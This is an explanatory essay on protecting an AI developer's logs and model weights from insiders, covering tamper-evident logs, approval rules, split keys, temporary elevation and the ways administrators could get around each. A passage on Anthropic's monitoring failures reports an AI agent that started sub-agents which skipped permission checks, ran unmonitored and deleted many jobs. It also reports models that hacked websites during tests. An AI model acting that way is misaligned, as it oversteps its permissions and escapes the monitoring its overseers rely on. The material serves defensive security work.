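A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, which is widely used, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, a one-character change gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore be used to identify the exact contents of a file.

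A hash chain extends this to a growing log. If H is the hash function, e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Each hash depends on its own entry and, through the previous hash, on every earlier entry, so the latest hash is a fingerprint of the whole log.

Suppose a log has five entries, and the third records that an administrator read the model weights. If she changes that entry, it no longer matches the hash h₃, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. But she can recompute h₃, h₄ and h₅ to make the altered log consistent again. A computer can do this in seconds, even for a million entries. A signature on h₅ doesn't stop her if she has the signing key, because she can sign the new value too.

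The administrator can't alter the log undetected if a witness, meaning a person or system outside her control, already has the original hash, h₅. Her new h₅ won't match the witness's copy unless she finds a different log with the same hash. The witness doesn't need to see the log entries, so a company could send its hashes to an outside auditor without revealing what its staff did.

A fingerprint protects only the entries that came before it. If the witness receives one every hour, the administrator has up to an hour to alter a new entry.

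### Merkle trees

To check a single entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs everything that came after it. For an entry in the middle of a log with 1,048,576 entries, that means about 16.8 megabytes, even if a 32-byte hash stands in for each later entry. A Merkle tree reduces this to 640 bytes.

To build the tree, the log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, whose hashes are h₁ to h₈, the tree looks like this:

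```
h12 = H(h1, h2)    h34 = H(h3, h4)
h56 = H(h5, h6)    h78 = H(h7, h8)
A = H(h12, h34)    B = H(h56, h78)
root = H(A, B)
```

An auditor who has the root wants to check that the third entry is in the log. The operator gives her the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and B. She hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get A, and combines A with B. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log.

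The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level halves the number of hashes. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log's length would add only 32 bytes to the proof.

The tree also lets a witness check that a log has only grown. Suppose the witness stored A when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends B and the new root. If H(A, B) equals the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

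*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed around these two kinds of proof. It assumes that the operator might be dishonest and that auditors will keep demanding proofs. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype could prove that an event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The smaller proofs make frequent checks practical, but the design still depends on auditors making those checks and keeping the old roots.

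### Witnesses who compare what they see

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log and show one to the witness and the other to an investigator. Each version would pass every check by itself, so the witness and the investigator would discover the difference only by comparing roots.

The operator can have several witnesses sign each root. An honest witness signs only if the new root extends the last one it signed, and investigators accept a root only if at least k of the n witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, so the operator needs at least that many dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting versions accepted. With five witnesses, the operator needs at least three dishonest ones if the threshold is four, but only one if the threshold is three.

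Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees on a large scale. Browsers use certificates, issued by companies called certificate authorities, to confirm that they have reached the right website. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's sites, among others. Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper, published a standard in 2013 under which authorities submit certificates to public logs. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested.

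Chrome and Safari generally reject public certificates that don't come with signed promises from the operators of such logs to include them. An unlogged certificate is therefore of little use, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log everything they issue. An AI developer could similarly set its storage system to release model weights only after it receives a receipt from the log. However, a super-administrator may well be able to reconfigure the company's storage, whereas a certificate authority can't reconfigure the world's browsers.

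### Secrets that a machine erases

A machine may run for hours without contact with a witness. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey described a way to protect what it has already recorded if an intruder then takes it over:

1. The machine and a separate trusted computer share a starting secret, a₁.
2. For each entry, the machine uses the current secret aⱼ to compute a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without the secret.
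3. It computes the next secret as aⱼ₊₁ = H(aⱼ) and erases aⱼ.

The trusted computer still has a₁, so it can compute every later secret and check every tag. An intruder who breaks in at entry 1,000 finds a₁₀₀₀ and can forge that entry and later ones, but can't run the hash function backward to get a₉₉₉. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The full design also encrypts the entries, so the intruder can't read the old ones.

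The intruder can still delete old entries, such as the last fifty, but can't write replacements with valid tags, so the log stops early. The trusted computer can detect this only if it can determine that the machine should have sent more entries.

Forward security helps less against a super-administrator who has run the machine from the start. She could have copied the first secret, a₁, before the machine erased it and used it to forge every entry since. The company therefore needs someone else to install a₁ where she can't read it, or a witness that already has fingerprints of the old entries.

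### Write-once storage

A witness can show that a log entry is missing but can't restore it. To preserve the entries themselves, a company needs storage that prevents deletion. AWS offers this through S3 Object Lock, which attaches a retention end date to each version of a file and has two modes, governance and compliance.

| Action before the end date | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
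| A user with ordinary delete permission deletes the version | AWS refuses | AWS refuses |
| An administrator with a special bypass permission deletes it | AWS allows it | AWS refuses |
| The account's root user deletes it | AWS allows it, unless a policy above the account blocks the bypass | AWS refuses |
| Someone shortens the retention period | Needs the bypass permission | Nobody can |
| Someone closes the account | AWS eventually deletes everything | AWS eventually deletes everything |

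Governance mode protects logs from accidents and staff with limited permissions, while compliance mode also protects them from super-administrators. AWS offers a separate "legal hold" with no end date, but anyone with the right permission can lift it.

The only way to delete a file in compliance mode before its retention period ends is to close the account. AWS keeps the contents of a closed account for 90 days, during which the customer can reopen it, and then deletes them. At the example company, an administrator of the management account could close the log account, even if a service control policy stopped the log account from closing itself. The logs would be lost if nobody noticed and reopened the account within the 90 days. The company could guard against this by sending a second copy of the logs to an account in an outside auditor's own cloud organization, which the company's administrators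 can't close.

An administrator has less noticeable options that leave the lock in place. If the company encrypted the logs with a key it manages in AWS, someone who can delete that key can make them unreadable. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key it generated, which gives the company some time to notice. The administrator could also remove the bucket's default retention rule, so that new log files would arrive without a lock, though the old files would stay protected.

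Compliance mode also prevents a company from deleting data it logged by mistake. If a program accidentally writes customers' personal data into a log, the company can't remove it until the retention period ends. A developer might reasonably test its settings with a retention period of a few days before committing to years.

### CloudTrail's signed digests

CloudTrail, AWS's service for recording activity in an account, combines a hash chain with a signing key that the customer never has. If the customer turns on log file validation, AWS signs and delivers a digest every hour. Each digest contains a list of that hour's log files, a hash of each file, and the hash and signature of the previous digest.

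An administrator at the example company who edits a log file can recompute its hash but can't sign a new digest, so the rebuilding described above fails. AWS sends a digest even for an hour with no activity, so an investigator can tell such an hour from one whose records are missing. Digests don't prevent deletion, so the company still has to store them and the logs under Object Lock. It also has to trust AWS, which could sign a false digest.

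The administrator could instead stop the recording, and AWS would then deliver no digests for that period. But AWS also keeps a separate 90-day history of actions that change an account's settings. Customers can't edit this history or turn it off, and it would show which account stopped the recording.

A more serious gap is that CloudTrail doesn't record reads of individual files by default. A company has to turn on these entries, which AWS calls data events, and pay for them. If the example company hadn't done so for its weights bucket, someone could copy the weights without the logs recording it, and every digest would still pass validation because nobody had altered the logs.

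### Two logging failures at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes at length how the company monitors internal use of its models. It also discloses two cases in which important events were never recorded. Neither case seems to have involved anyone hiding something.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers didn't run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors generated some 133 million exchanges on the platforms in that time. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so no reviewer received anything.

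Anthropic could investigate afterward because it had kept the transcripts regardless of that setting. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

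A hash chain over the record of flags would have passed every check for those eleven months, because an empty log is internally consistent. Counting the flags might have worked better. The later search found about 109 high-risk transcripts a month, and although the original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, months with none should have looked wrong. Anyone who had compared the red-teaming exercises with the flags they should have produced would probably also have found the gap.

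The other failure involved an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic didn't log or automatically monitor this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs.

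Anthropic found these agents because of the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that had copied files instead of deleting jobs might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its monitoring still misses some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters, though the company plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work centrally.

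A super-administrator could create either gap on purpose, just by changing a setting or running a program from an account that the monitoring doesn't cover. This would leave no altered entries for a witness to find. Anthropic concluded from the classifier failure that it was more likely to have "other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web.

### Finding entries that were never written

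A blog post on the failures, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends keeping logging separate from the switches that turn off protections, so that a company can disable a classifier for a test and still record what passes through. It also suggests two ways to look for missing log entries.

One way to find missing log entries is to compare the log with an independent record of the same activity. Before a system lets a request through, a separate service issues a receipt with an identifier. Any identifier that appears on a receipt but not in the log belongs to a request that the log missed. The comparison is useful against an administrator only if she can't edit both the receipts and the log. At the example company, a different team could compare the log of reads from the weights bucket with the cloud provider's figures for how much data left it. A large transfer with no matching log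 entries would deserve an explanation.

The other is to send test inputs that should cause a known response. The example company could have a test account open a dummy file in the weights bucket every hour and check that a log entry appears. Someone would then notice an accidental outage like the one at Anthropic within about an hour. A dishonest administrator might get around this by filtering out only her own entries, so the company also needs to alert someone she doesn't control whenever the logging settings change.

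### Who reads the records

Even complete, unaltered records can go unread. Anthropic's models gained unintended internet access during some tests and hacked real websites in three incidents. thezvi points out that the company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that these were the only incidents.

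Large companies produce too many records for people to read, so they rely on software and samples. ai.rud.is lists the sampling rates for Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use, which range from every item in some categories to 0.02 percent in others. Researchers then review about 50 cases a week by hand. One monitor reads 0.2 percent of a category that includes much of the less common tool use. If it picks items at random, the chance that it reads at least one of n suspicious actions is

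1 − 0.998ⁿ

For ten actions the chance is about 2 percent, and it takes 347 actions to reach an even chance. Other monitors may catch some of the same activity, but sampling at this rate is much better at catching repeated misbehavior than a single theft. An administrator needs to copy the weights only once, so a company should have someone review every unusual read of them.

Whoever reads the logs must also be free to report what they find. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of a report by Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms for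 future reviews now that Anthropic has announced a policy on independent evaluators that describes greater access to information.

At the example company, an outside auditor who receives hourly fingerprints of the log could prove that someone had altered an entry, but would not learn from them that the chief executive's adviser had joined the research engineers' group. The auditor would have to read the entries to notice that, and would also need the right to take concerns to the board without the chief executive's consent.

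## Requiring several people to approve root-level actions

Multi-party authorization can prevent a misuse of power that logs and witnesses could expose only afterward. The system carries out an action only if at least k of n named people approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this idea separation of privilege and included it among their eight design principles in 1975. They reasoned that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

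In most computer systems, the requirement that a second person approve an action is a rule in a database. Someone has permission to edit that database, and could use it to remove the requirement.

### Approval rules and divided keys

When software enforces an approval rule, a program receives each request and carries it out once enough people agree. The program is able to act without their approval, so the rule depends on the people who control the program. An administrator who can turn off the rule, change the list of approvers or sign in as an approver doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

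A company can instead make the action depend on a cryptographic key split among several people. An administrator who edits the list of approvers still doesn't have the whole key.

Adi Shamir described the standard way to divide a key in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Suppose a company wants any three of five people to be able to recover the secret number 9. It picks two more numbers at random, here 4 and 2, and uses all three numbers to define a parabola. Each person's share is the parabola's height at a different point. The company replaces each height with its remainder after division by 31, a prime number, so that the shares don't reveal the secret's rough size.

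```
q(x) = 9 + 4x + 2x²
share 1 = 15
share 2 = 25
share 3 = 8
share 4 = 26
share 5 = 17
```

The secret is q(0), the height of the curve at zero. For the first three people, the formula for finding it is

q(0) = 3 × share 1 − 3 × share 2 + share 3

This gives 45 − 75 + 8 = −22, and adding 31 gives 9. Other groups of three have different multipliers but give the same answer.

If only the first two people cooperate, they can work out that the secret is one more than share 3. But share 3 could be any number from 0 to 30, so the secret could be too, and they have learned nothing about it. Real systems use a prime with 70 or more digits, so nobody can try every possibility.

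### Signing without reassembling the key

Shamir's example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive has a card with one share of the signing key, and a signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. A dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a signature. But the device briefly holds the whole key, so someone who had tampered with the device could save a copy and sign alone from then on.

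Threshold signing avoids this. Each person uses their share to compute a partial signature, and a computer combines the partial signatures into a complete one. In a simplified scheme, a signature is the key multiplied by a hash of the message. If the hash is 5, the calculation with the shares above is:

```
partial 1 = 15 × 5 = 13
partial 2 = 25 × 5 = 1
partial 3 =  8 × 5 = 9
signature = 3 × 13 − 3 × 1 + 9 = 14
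```

Signing with the whole key gives the same result, since 9 × 5 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 31. The computer that combined the partial signatures never had the key. This version would be useless because anyone could divide the signature by the hash to find the key. Real schemes such as BLS signatures do the multiplication on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to reverse it.

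Splitting a key among several people still requires some trust. If one person creates the key and then divides it, that person can keep a copy, so in careful designs the participants generate their shares together. Signers also need a reliable way to see what they are signing. If they all read requests on the same web page, whoever runs that page could show them a routine update while they approve something else.

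The system that checks the signature also has an administrator. If she can replace the public key it trusts with one of her own, she can sign alone.

### Choosing the number of approvers

A higher threshold makes collusion harder but also makes it harder to gather enough approvers. Shamir noted that if everyone must agree, each member has a veto that can paralyze the group. With five people and a threshold of three, any three can act, and any three can block an action by refusing.

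Suppose each of the five is corrupt with probability 0.02, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of them are corrupt is

P = Σ C(5, i) × 0.02ⁱ × 0.98⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 5

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from five. The same formula gives the chance of finding enough approvers if each is reachable with probability 0.9.

| Approvals required | Chance that enough approvers are corrupt | Chance that enough are reachable |
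|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.096 | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.0038 | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00008 | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0000008 | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.000000003 | 59.0% |

The top row describes five administrators who can each act alone. Requiring three of the five to approve cuts the risk by a factor of about 1,200, and less than 1 percent of requests fail for lack of approvers. Requiring a fourth approval looks even safer, but about one request in twelve would fail, and staff would soon want a way around the rule.

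Nobody knows the real probability that an administrator is corrupt, and 0.02 is only an illustration. The comparison between rows is more useful than any single figure, but it holds only if the approvers are independent.

### When approvers are not independent

Suppose all five approvers report to the same manager, and there is a 1 percent chance that the manager will order them to approve something harmful and they will obey. The risk rises from 0.00008 to about 0.01, roughly 130 times as high, and requiring all five to approve would hardly change it. A company reduces this risk more by choosing approvers from different reporting lines than by adding approvers from the same team.

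*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers about the company's practices, warns that people may feel pressure to approve requests from managers or senior colleagues. It suggests letting them refer doubtful requests to a security team. It also warns that when all the approvers at a large company use similar workstations managed by one team, an intruder who can take over one workstation can probably take over several. Google therefore requires a further confirmation from a different kind of device, such as a phone. This protects against hijacked workstations, but it doesn't replace approval by a second person, because a dishonest employee can still confirm her own request on her own phone.

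Device management systems are an obvious target for this reason. On March 11, 2026, a cyberattack hit the Microsoft environment of Stryker, a US medical technology company. A week later CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organizations to secure the systems they use to manage staff devices, and to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices.

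Approvers who rarely refuse anything can also stop reading requests. Suppose one of the five is dishonest, submits a harmful request, approves it herself and needs two more approvals. If each of the four honest approvers has a 30 percent chance of approving without reading, she succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Many approval systems don't let people approve their own requests. She would then need three careless colleagues, which lowers her chance to about 8 percent.

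The book recommends giving approvers enough context to judge a request and, where possible, asking them to approve a specific action instead of broad access. An engineer who approves an hour of administrator access, rather than a request to restart one server, doesn't know what the requester will do. A company could also test whether approvers are paying attention by occasionally submitting requests they should refuse.

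Google applies a similar rule to its own software. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Google checks that the code running on its production machines has been reviewed, especially if that code can access user data. Without such a check, one engineer could rewrite the program that counts approvals.

### The DNS root key ceremonies

One of the most public uses of multi-party control protects the top of the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names such as example.com into network addresses. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, holds a key that computers around the world use to check that top-level records are genuine. Four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at a secure site in California or Virginia to use the key.

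The key is in hardware security modules locked in a safe. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, who come from the internet community and don't work for ICANN. Each officer has a physical key to a deposit box containing a smartcard, and the module needs cards from at least three officers to sign. ICANN's staff control the building and the safes, so the officers can't sign without the staff either. The participants follow a published script, and ICANN streams the ceremony online.

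The module contains the whole key and its software counts the cards, so this is not threshold signing, and the participants have to trust the module's manufacturer. ICANN's original design did use secret sharing for disaster recovery. Seven other volunteers had shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and recovery needed five of them.

In February 2020, a faulty lock kept staff from opening a safe and delayed a ceremony by four days. Then the pandemic stopped most of the officers from traveling. If each officer were unreachable 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, fewer than three of the seven would be available at only about one ceremony in 5,700, but the pandemic affected all of them at once.

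For the April ceremony, officers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags and watched remotely while staff used the cards. The officers could object to what they saw, but they no longer physically controlled the cards. ICANN also produced nine months of signatures instead of three so that it could wait longer before the next ceremony. A company that requires several approvers should decide in advance what to do if a single event keeps most of them away.

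### AWS's approval teams

AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell approval features for administrators. These features rely on software rules, and each covers only certain actions.

On AWS, a company creates a team of approvers and sets how many of them must approve a request. According to AWS's *Create an approval team*, the team must have at least three members, and at least two must approve. With the probabilities used above, a team of three has a 0.12 percent chance that at least two members are corrupt and a 97.2 percent chance that at least two are reachable.

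The feature protects its own rules fairly well. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026), a draft guide for its European cloud, states that an administrator needs a team's approval to change or delete it. A company can also require approval to disconnect the team from the backups it protects.

But multi-party approval covers few actions. AWS's main guide, *What is Multi-party approval?*, lists access to a special kind of backup vault and the import of root certificates into a service for payment keys. AWS (2026) added the certificates in April, and even people who already have permission to import them need approval. A root certificate determines which other keys the service will trust, so an administrator can no longer substitute her own public key without approval. The list doesn't include editing service control policies, creating administrators or signing in as root.

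The approvers sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's staff sign-in service, so an administrator of that service could reset several approvers' credentials and vote as each of them. In February, AWS (2026) began emailing each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within 10 minutes to cast a vote. The code stops an administrator who controls the sign-in service but can't read the approvers' email. At the example company, any of the four identity administrators could still get the code, because staff also sign in to their email through the identity provider.

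In March, AWS also introduced test approvals so that companies can find approvers who have left or stopped responding (AWS, *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). These tests measure whether approvers respond, but not whether they read what they approve.

### Google's two approval features

When multi-party approval is on, Google Workspace requires one other administrator to approve a protected change. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* lists the protected settings, which include those for second factors, account recovery, sign-in through an outside identity provider and domain-wide delegation. A super administrator who wanted to use domain-wide delegation to let a program read everyone's email would need a second super administrator to agree.

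The list doesn't include granting administrator roles, so a super administrator could promote another account she controls and use it to approve her own request. Super administrators can also turn the feature off. The feature is off by default and available only in some editions, to customers with at least two super administrators.

Whether an action needs approval can also depend on how someone performs it. Google (2025) extended approval to exports from Vault, its tool for searching and preserving a company's data, but not to exports through the API, the interface that programs use. An administrator could therefore avoid the rule by writing a short script.

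Since June 2025, a reviewer has also needed permission to make the change herself, according to Google's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025). Google says reviewers should have direct authority over what they approve. The disadvantage is that every reviewer could also request changes, so a company can't appoint an outsider with no other power, such as an auditor.

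Google Cloud has a separate tool, Privileged Access Manager, that lets people request a role for a limited time. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes up to two rounds of approval, each with up to five approvals. The second round requires a paid security product, according to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*.

An approval requirement doesn't stop people who already have a permission or can grant it to themselves. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* gives the example of liens, which block the deletion of a project. Someone who already has the old "owner" permissions can remove a lien and delete the project alone. Privileged Access Manager adds entries to the ordinary access policy and removes them later, so an Organization Administrator who can edit that policy can give herself the role without a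 request.

Software can also approve requests, for example after checking that a repair ticket exists. Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* explains that a settings administrator must first allow this, and that the approver can be a service account or an AI agent's identity. Anyone who controls that program or can create false tickets can then obtain its approval. If one person controls two such programs, two approvals may come from only that person.

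### Microsoft's approval features

In Microsoft Entra, a company can make people eligible for a role and require approval each time they activate it. People can't approve their own requests, but the first approver to respond decides. Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, confirms that a company can't require approval from two people.

When a request needs approval from only one of several approvers, adding approvers makes collusion easier. If each approver is corrupt with probability 0.02, a dishonest requester with two possible approvers has about a 4 percent chance that at least one would help her. With four, the chance is almost 8 percent. However, having more approvers also makes it more likely that one is available to respond.

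Tenable's *5.3.4 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Global Administrator role activation* notes that the approval requirement covers only activation by eligible users. An administrator who can assign roles directly can bypass it, and Microsoft lets a Privileged Role Administrator edit it. Microsoft also warns of a lockout in which no one can approve requests because every top administrator needs approval to activate the role, none is active, and nobody has named specific approvers.

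Intune, Microsoft's product for managing staff computers and phones, has a stronger approval requirement. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes approval policies for wiping devices, running scripts, deploying apps and changing Intune roles. Changes to the policies themselves are covered too, and even a Global Administrator needs someone else's approval. In a post about securing Intune, Microsoft (2026) adds that the rule applies to API requests, which closes the kind of gap Google left in Vault.

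Intune identifies approvers by their membership in a security group, which administrators manage in Entra. Unless the company also protects that group, someone who can add a second account to it could use that account to approve their own requests.

| Feature | Approvals required | Some actions it covers | Some ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS approval teams | At least two | Access to protected backups, root certificates for payment keys | Resetting approvers' credentials, if the same person can read their email |
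| Google Workspace | One | Second-factor settings, account recovery, domain-wide delegation | Promoting another account, turning the feature off |
| Google Cloud | Up to five in each of two rounds | Temporary grants of a role | Editing the access policy directly |
| Entra role activation | One | Activating Global Administrator and other roles | Assigning the role directly, editing the requirement |
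| Intune | One | Device wipes, scripts, Intune roles, approval policies | Adding an account to the approvers' group |

### A three-of-five rule at the example company

Suppose the example company wants three of five people to approve any change to the service control policy that protects its logs. AWS's approval teams don't cover such changes, so the company removes the permission to change the policy from everyone's role and gives it to a small program that makes the change after three approvals. The five approvers sign in to the program through the identity provider.

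The rule requires three approvals, but one person can still get around it. Any of the four identity administrators could sign in as three of the approvers, and an engineer who maintains the program could change it to stop counting approvals.

The company can close each of these routes. It can register each approver's security key directly with the program, so that the identity provider can't replace it, and require a second engineer to review changes to the code. It also has to stop administrators of the management account from giving the permission back to themselves, and keep any one person from gaining root access there. An emergency procedure that skips approval would let one person act alone again, unless it also requires several people. Microsoft advises companies to document such a procedure and review each use afterward. The review helps detect misuse but doesn't prevent it.

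A company may also require several people to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both described two-party controls for some sensitive access. The company could encrypt a backup copy that it rarely opens and divide the key among five people, so that no administrator could read the backup alone. The working copies are harder to protect. Training jobs and the servers that answer users' requests need the weights in readable form all day, and the company can't gather the key holders every time a machine restarts. A program therefore has to obtain the key automatically, and a cluster administrator who can run or alter that program can obtain the weights without using the backup.

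## Temporary elevation in place of permanent administrators

Besides requiring approval before an administrator acts, a company can limit when she is able to act. Under just-in-time elevation, an administrator works from an ordinary account, requests a powerful role when she needs it, and loses it after a set time. OpenAI, for example, has described giving its staff access that expires.

### Standing, eligible and active privilege

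A standing privilege is a permission that an account has even when no one is using it. Privileged Identity Management, Microsoft's elevation service for Entra and Azure, offers two types of role assignment. Someone with an active assignment can use the role without doing anything first, while someone with an eligible assignment has to activate the role and then has it only for a limited time. Either type can have an end date or be permanent, so a person can be permanently eligible for a role that she uses for a few hours a week.

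Microsoft states that permanent and eligible administrators get the same access. Eligibility reduces the permissions an account has now, but not those it can obtain, so an auditor needs a list of eligible people as well as active ones. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* notes that no single PowerShell command lists both kinds of temporary assignment, so the auditor has to run more than one.

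### One request from start to finish

Suppose the example company uses Entra as its identity provider and makes its four identity administrators eligible for the Global Administrator role. One of them needs to fix a sign-in setting.

1. **Reason.** She picks the role, enters a reason and chooses how long she needs it. The company sets the maximum, which Microsoft allows to be anywhere from one to 24 hours. The company can also require a ticket number, but Entra doesn't check it against a ticketing system, so an invented number works.
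2. **Authentication.** Entra can require a second factor. It may not ask for one if she already used it earlier in the session, so the company may want to require a different method for activation.
3. **Approval.** If the company requires approval, the approvers have 24 hours to respond, according to Microsoft. After that she has to submit a new request. If the company doesn't require approval, she can start work immediately.
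4. **Temporary access.** Entra activates the role, and the tokens it issues to her now carry it. The other top administrators get an email and can remove the role early.
5. **Expiry.** Entra removes the role when the time runs out.
6. **Review.** The company can check the record of what she requested and did, and periodically ask whether she still needs to be eligible.

The conditions in step 2 apply only to activation. Microsoft gives the example of a user who activates a role on a company-managed computer, then signs in from an unmanaged one and uses the role there. To prevent this, the company has to write a second rule that covers anyone signing in with an active role.

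### Fifteen-minute root sessions on AWS

The root user of an AWS member account is an extreme case of standing privilege, because its password works all year even if the company needs it only once. In November 2024, AWS began letting companies manage these users centrally (AWS, 2024). A company can delete the root passwords, access keys and second-factor devices of its member accounts and block password recovery. Member accounts it creates afterward start without a root password.

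Administrators can still make some root-only repairs. Someone in the management account, or in a member account that the company has delegated for this purpose, requests a root session in the account that needs the repair. According to AWS, the session lasts at most 15 minutes, and service control policies still apply to it. Each session allows only one of five tasks:

- check which root credentials exist
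- delete the root credentials
- allow password recovery
- remove a faulty access policy from a storage bucket
- remove a faulty access policy from a message queue

Someone who steals the credentials for one of these sessions gets a few minutes to do one task. A company with 100 member accounts also has 100 fewer root passwords to protect.

Some of the tasks have effects that outlast the session. AWS explains that once an administrator allows password recovery, anyone who can read the root user's mailbox can set a new password and sign in as root. Recovery doesn't restore the old second-factor devices. Removing a bucket's policy also removes any rule in it that stops administrators of the bucket's own account from reading the weights. A company can restrict which tasks each administrator may request, and it should reserve password recovery for very few people.

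The management account is an exception. AWS states that its root user must still exist with a known credential, so the most powerful root user in the organization keeps its standing privilege.

### Exposure for eight administrators

A rough measure of exposure is the number of privileged account-hours in a year, meaning the hours in which each account has its powerful role, added up over all accounts. Suppose the example company has eight administrators: four for the identity provider, two for the cloud and two for the cluster. If their roles are permanent, the total is

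8 × 24 × 365 = 70,080

If each of them instead activates a role for four hours a week, it is

8 × 4 × 52 = 1,664

This cuts the time each administrator's role is active by about 98 percent. A thief who steals one administrator's open session at a random moment has a 2.4 percent chance of finding the role active (4 hours out of the 168 in a week). If the administrators' hours are independent, at least one of the eight has an active role about 18 percent of the time.

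The reduction depends on how long people keep their roles. In a training exercise, Microsoft advises someone with an hour and a half of work to request two hours. If each administrator has four one-hour jobs a week, on different days, but requests eight hours each time, the total rises to 13,312 hours and the reduction shrinks to 81 percent.

Programs can undo much of the gain. Azure doesn't let a company make a program eligible for a role, because a program can't perform the activation steps. A program that needs a powerful role therefore holds it permanently, for 8,760 hours a year, which is more than five times the combined total for the eight people.

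| Arrangement | Privileged account-hours a year | Administrators who can obtain a role |
|---|---|---|
| Eight permanent administrators | 70,080 | 8 |
| Eight eligible administrators, eight hours on four days a week | 13,312 | 8 |
| Eight eligible administrators, four hours a week | 1,664 | 8 |
| The same, plus one program with a permanent role | 10,424 | 8, plus anyone who controls the program |

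Temporary elevation works best against theft of unused credentials and accidents during ordinary work. An administrator who runs a faulty script from her everyday account can't delete the whole training cluster with it. The 98 percent figure overstates the protection against an intruder who controls her computer for a week and waits for her to activate the role. If he has her password and second factor, he can activate it himself unless someone else has to approve.

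Temporary elevation does little against a dishonest administrator. The same eight people can still obtain a role, and any of them can give a plausible reason for needing it. An hour as Global Administrator is long enough to give another account a permanent role, or to turn on the Azure access described earlier, which stays on after the role expires. If the company doesn't require approval, the minimum coalition (the smallest number of people who can together obtain every permission) is still one.

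### The claim of zero standing privilege

Some vendors go further and promise "zero standing privileges". Under the strict test in an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, this means "no privileged roles or accounts exist that an attacker could compromise." A service that lets people activate existing roles fails the test. With zero standing privileges, the company creates new roles and permissions when someone needs access and deletes them after the session.

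Temporary elevation helps because an intruder can't take over a role that doesn't exist yet. But some program must be able to create the role whenever a request arrives. That program has standing privilege, and so do the people who can change its code or rules.

The vendors' own setup instructions confirm this. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot access to Azure resources denied in Privileged Identity Management*, from its documentation for Azure in China, says the service's own account should always have the User Access Administrator role, the same role a Global Administrator gets by elevating their access. If the account loses that role in part of Azure, the elevation service stops working there.

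Google Cloud tells customers to give its Privileged Access Manager a permanent role too, and to exempt the service from their deny policies. The people who configure it for a whole organization need permission to change the organization's access policy, and that permission already makes them super-administrators.

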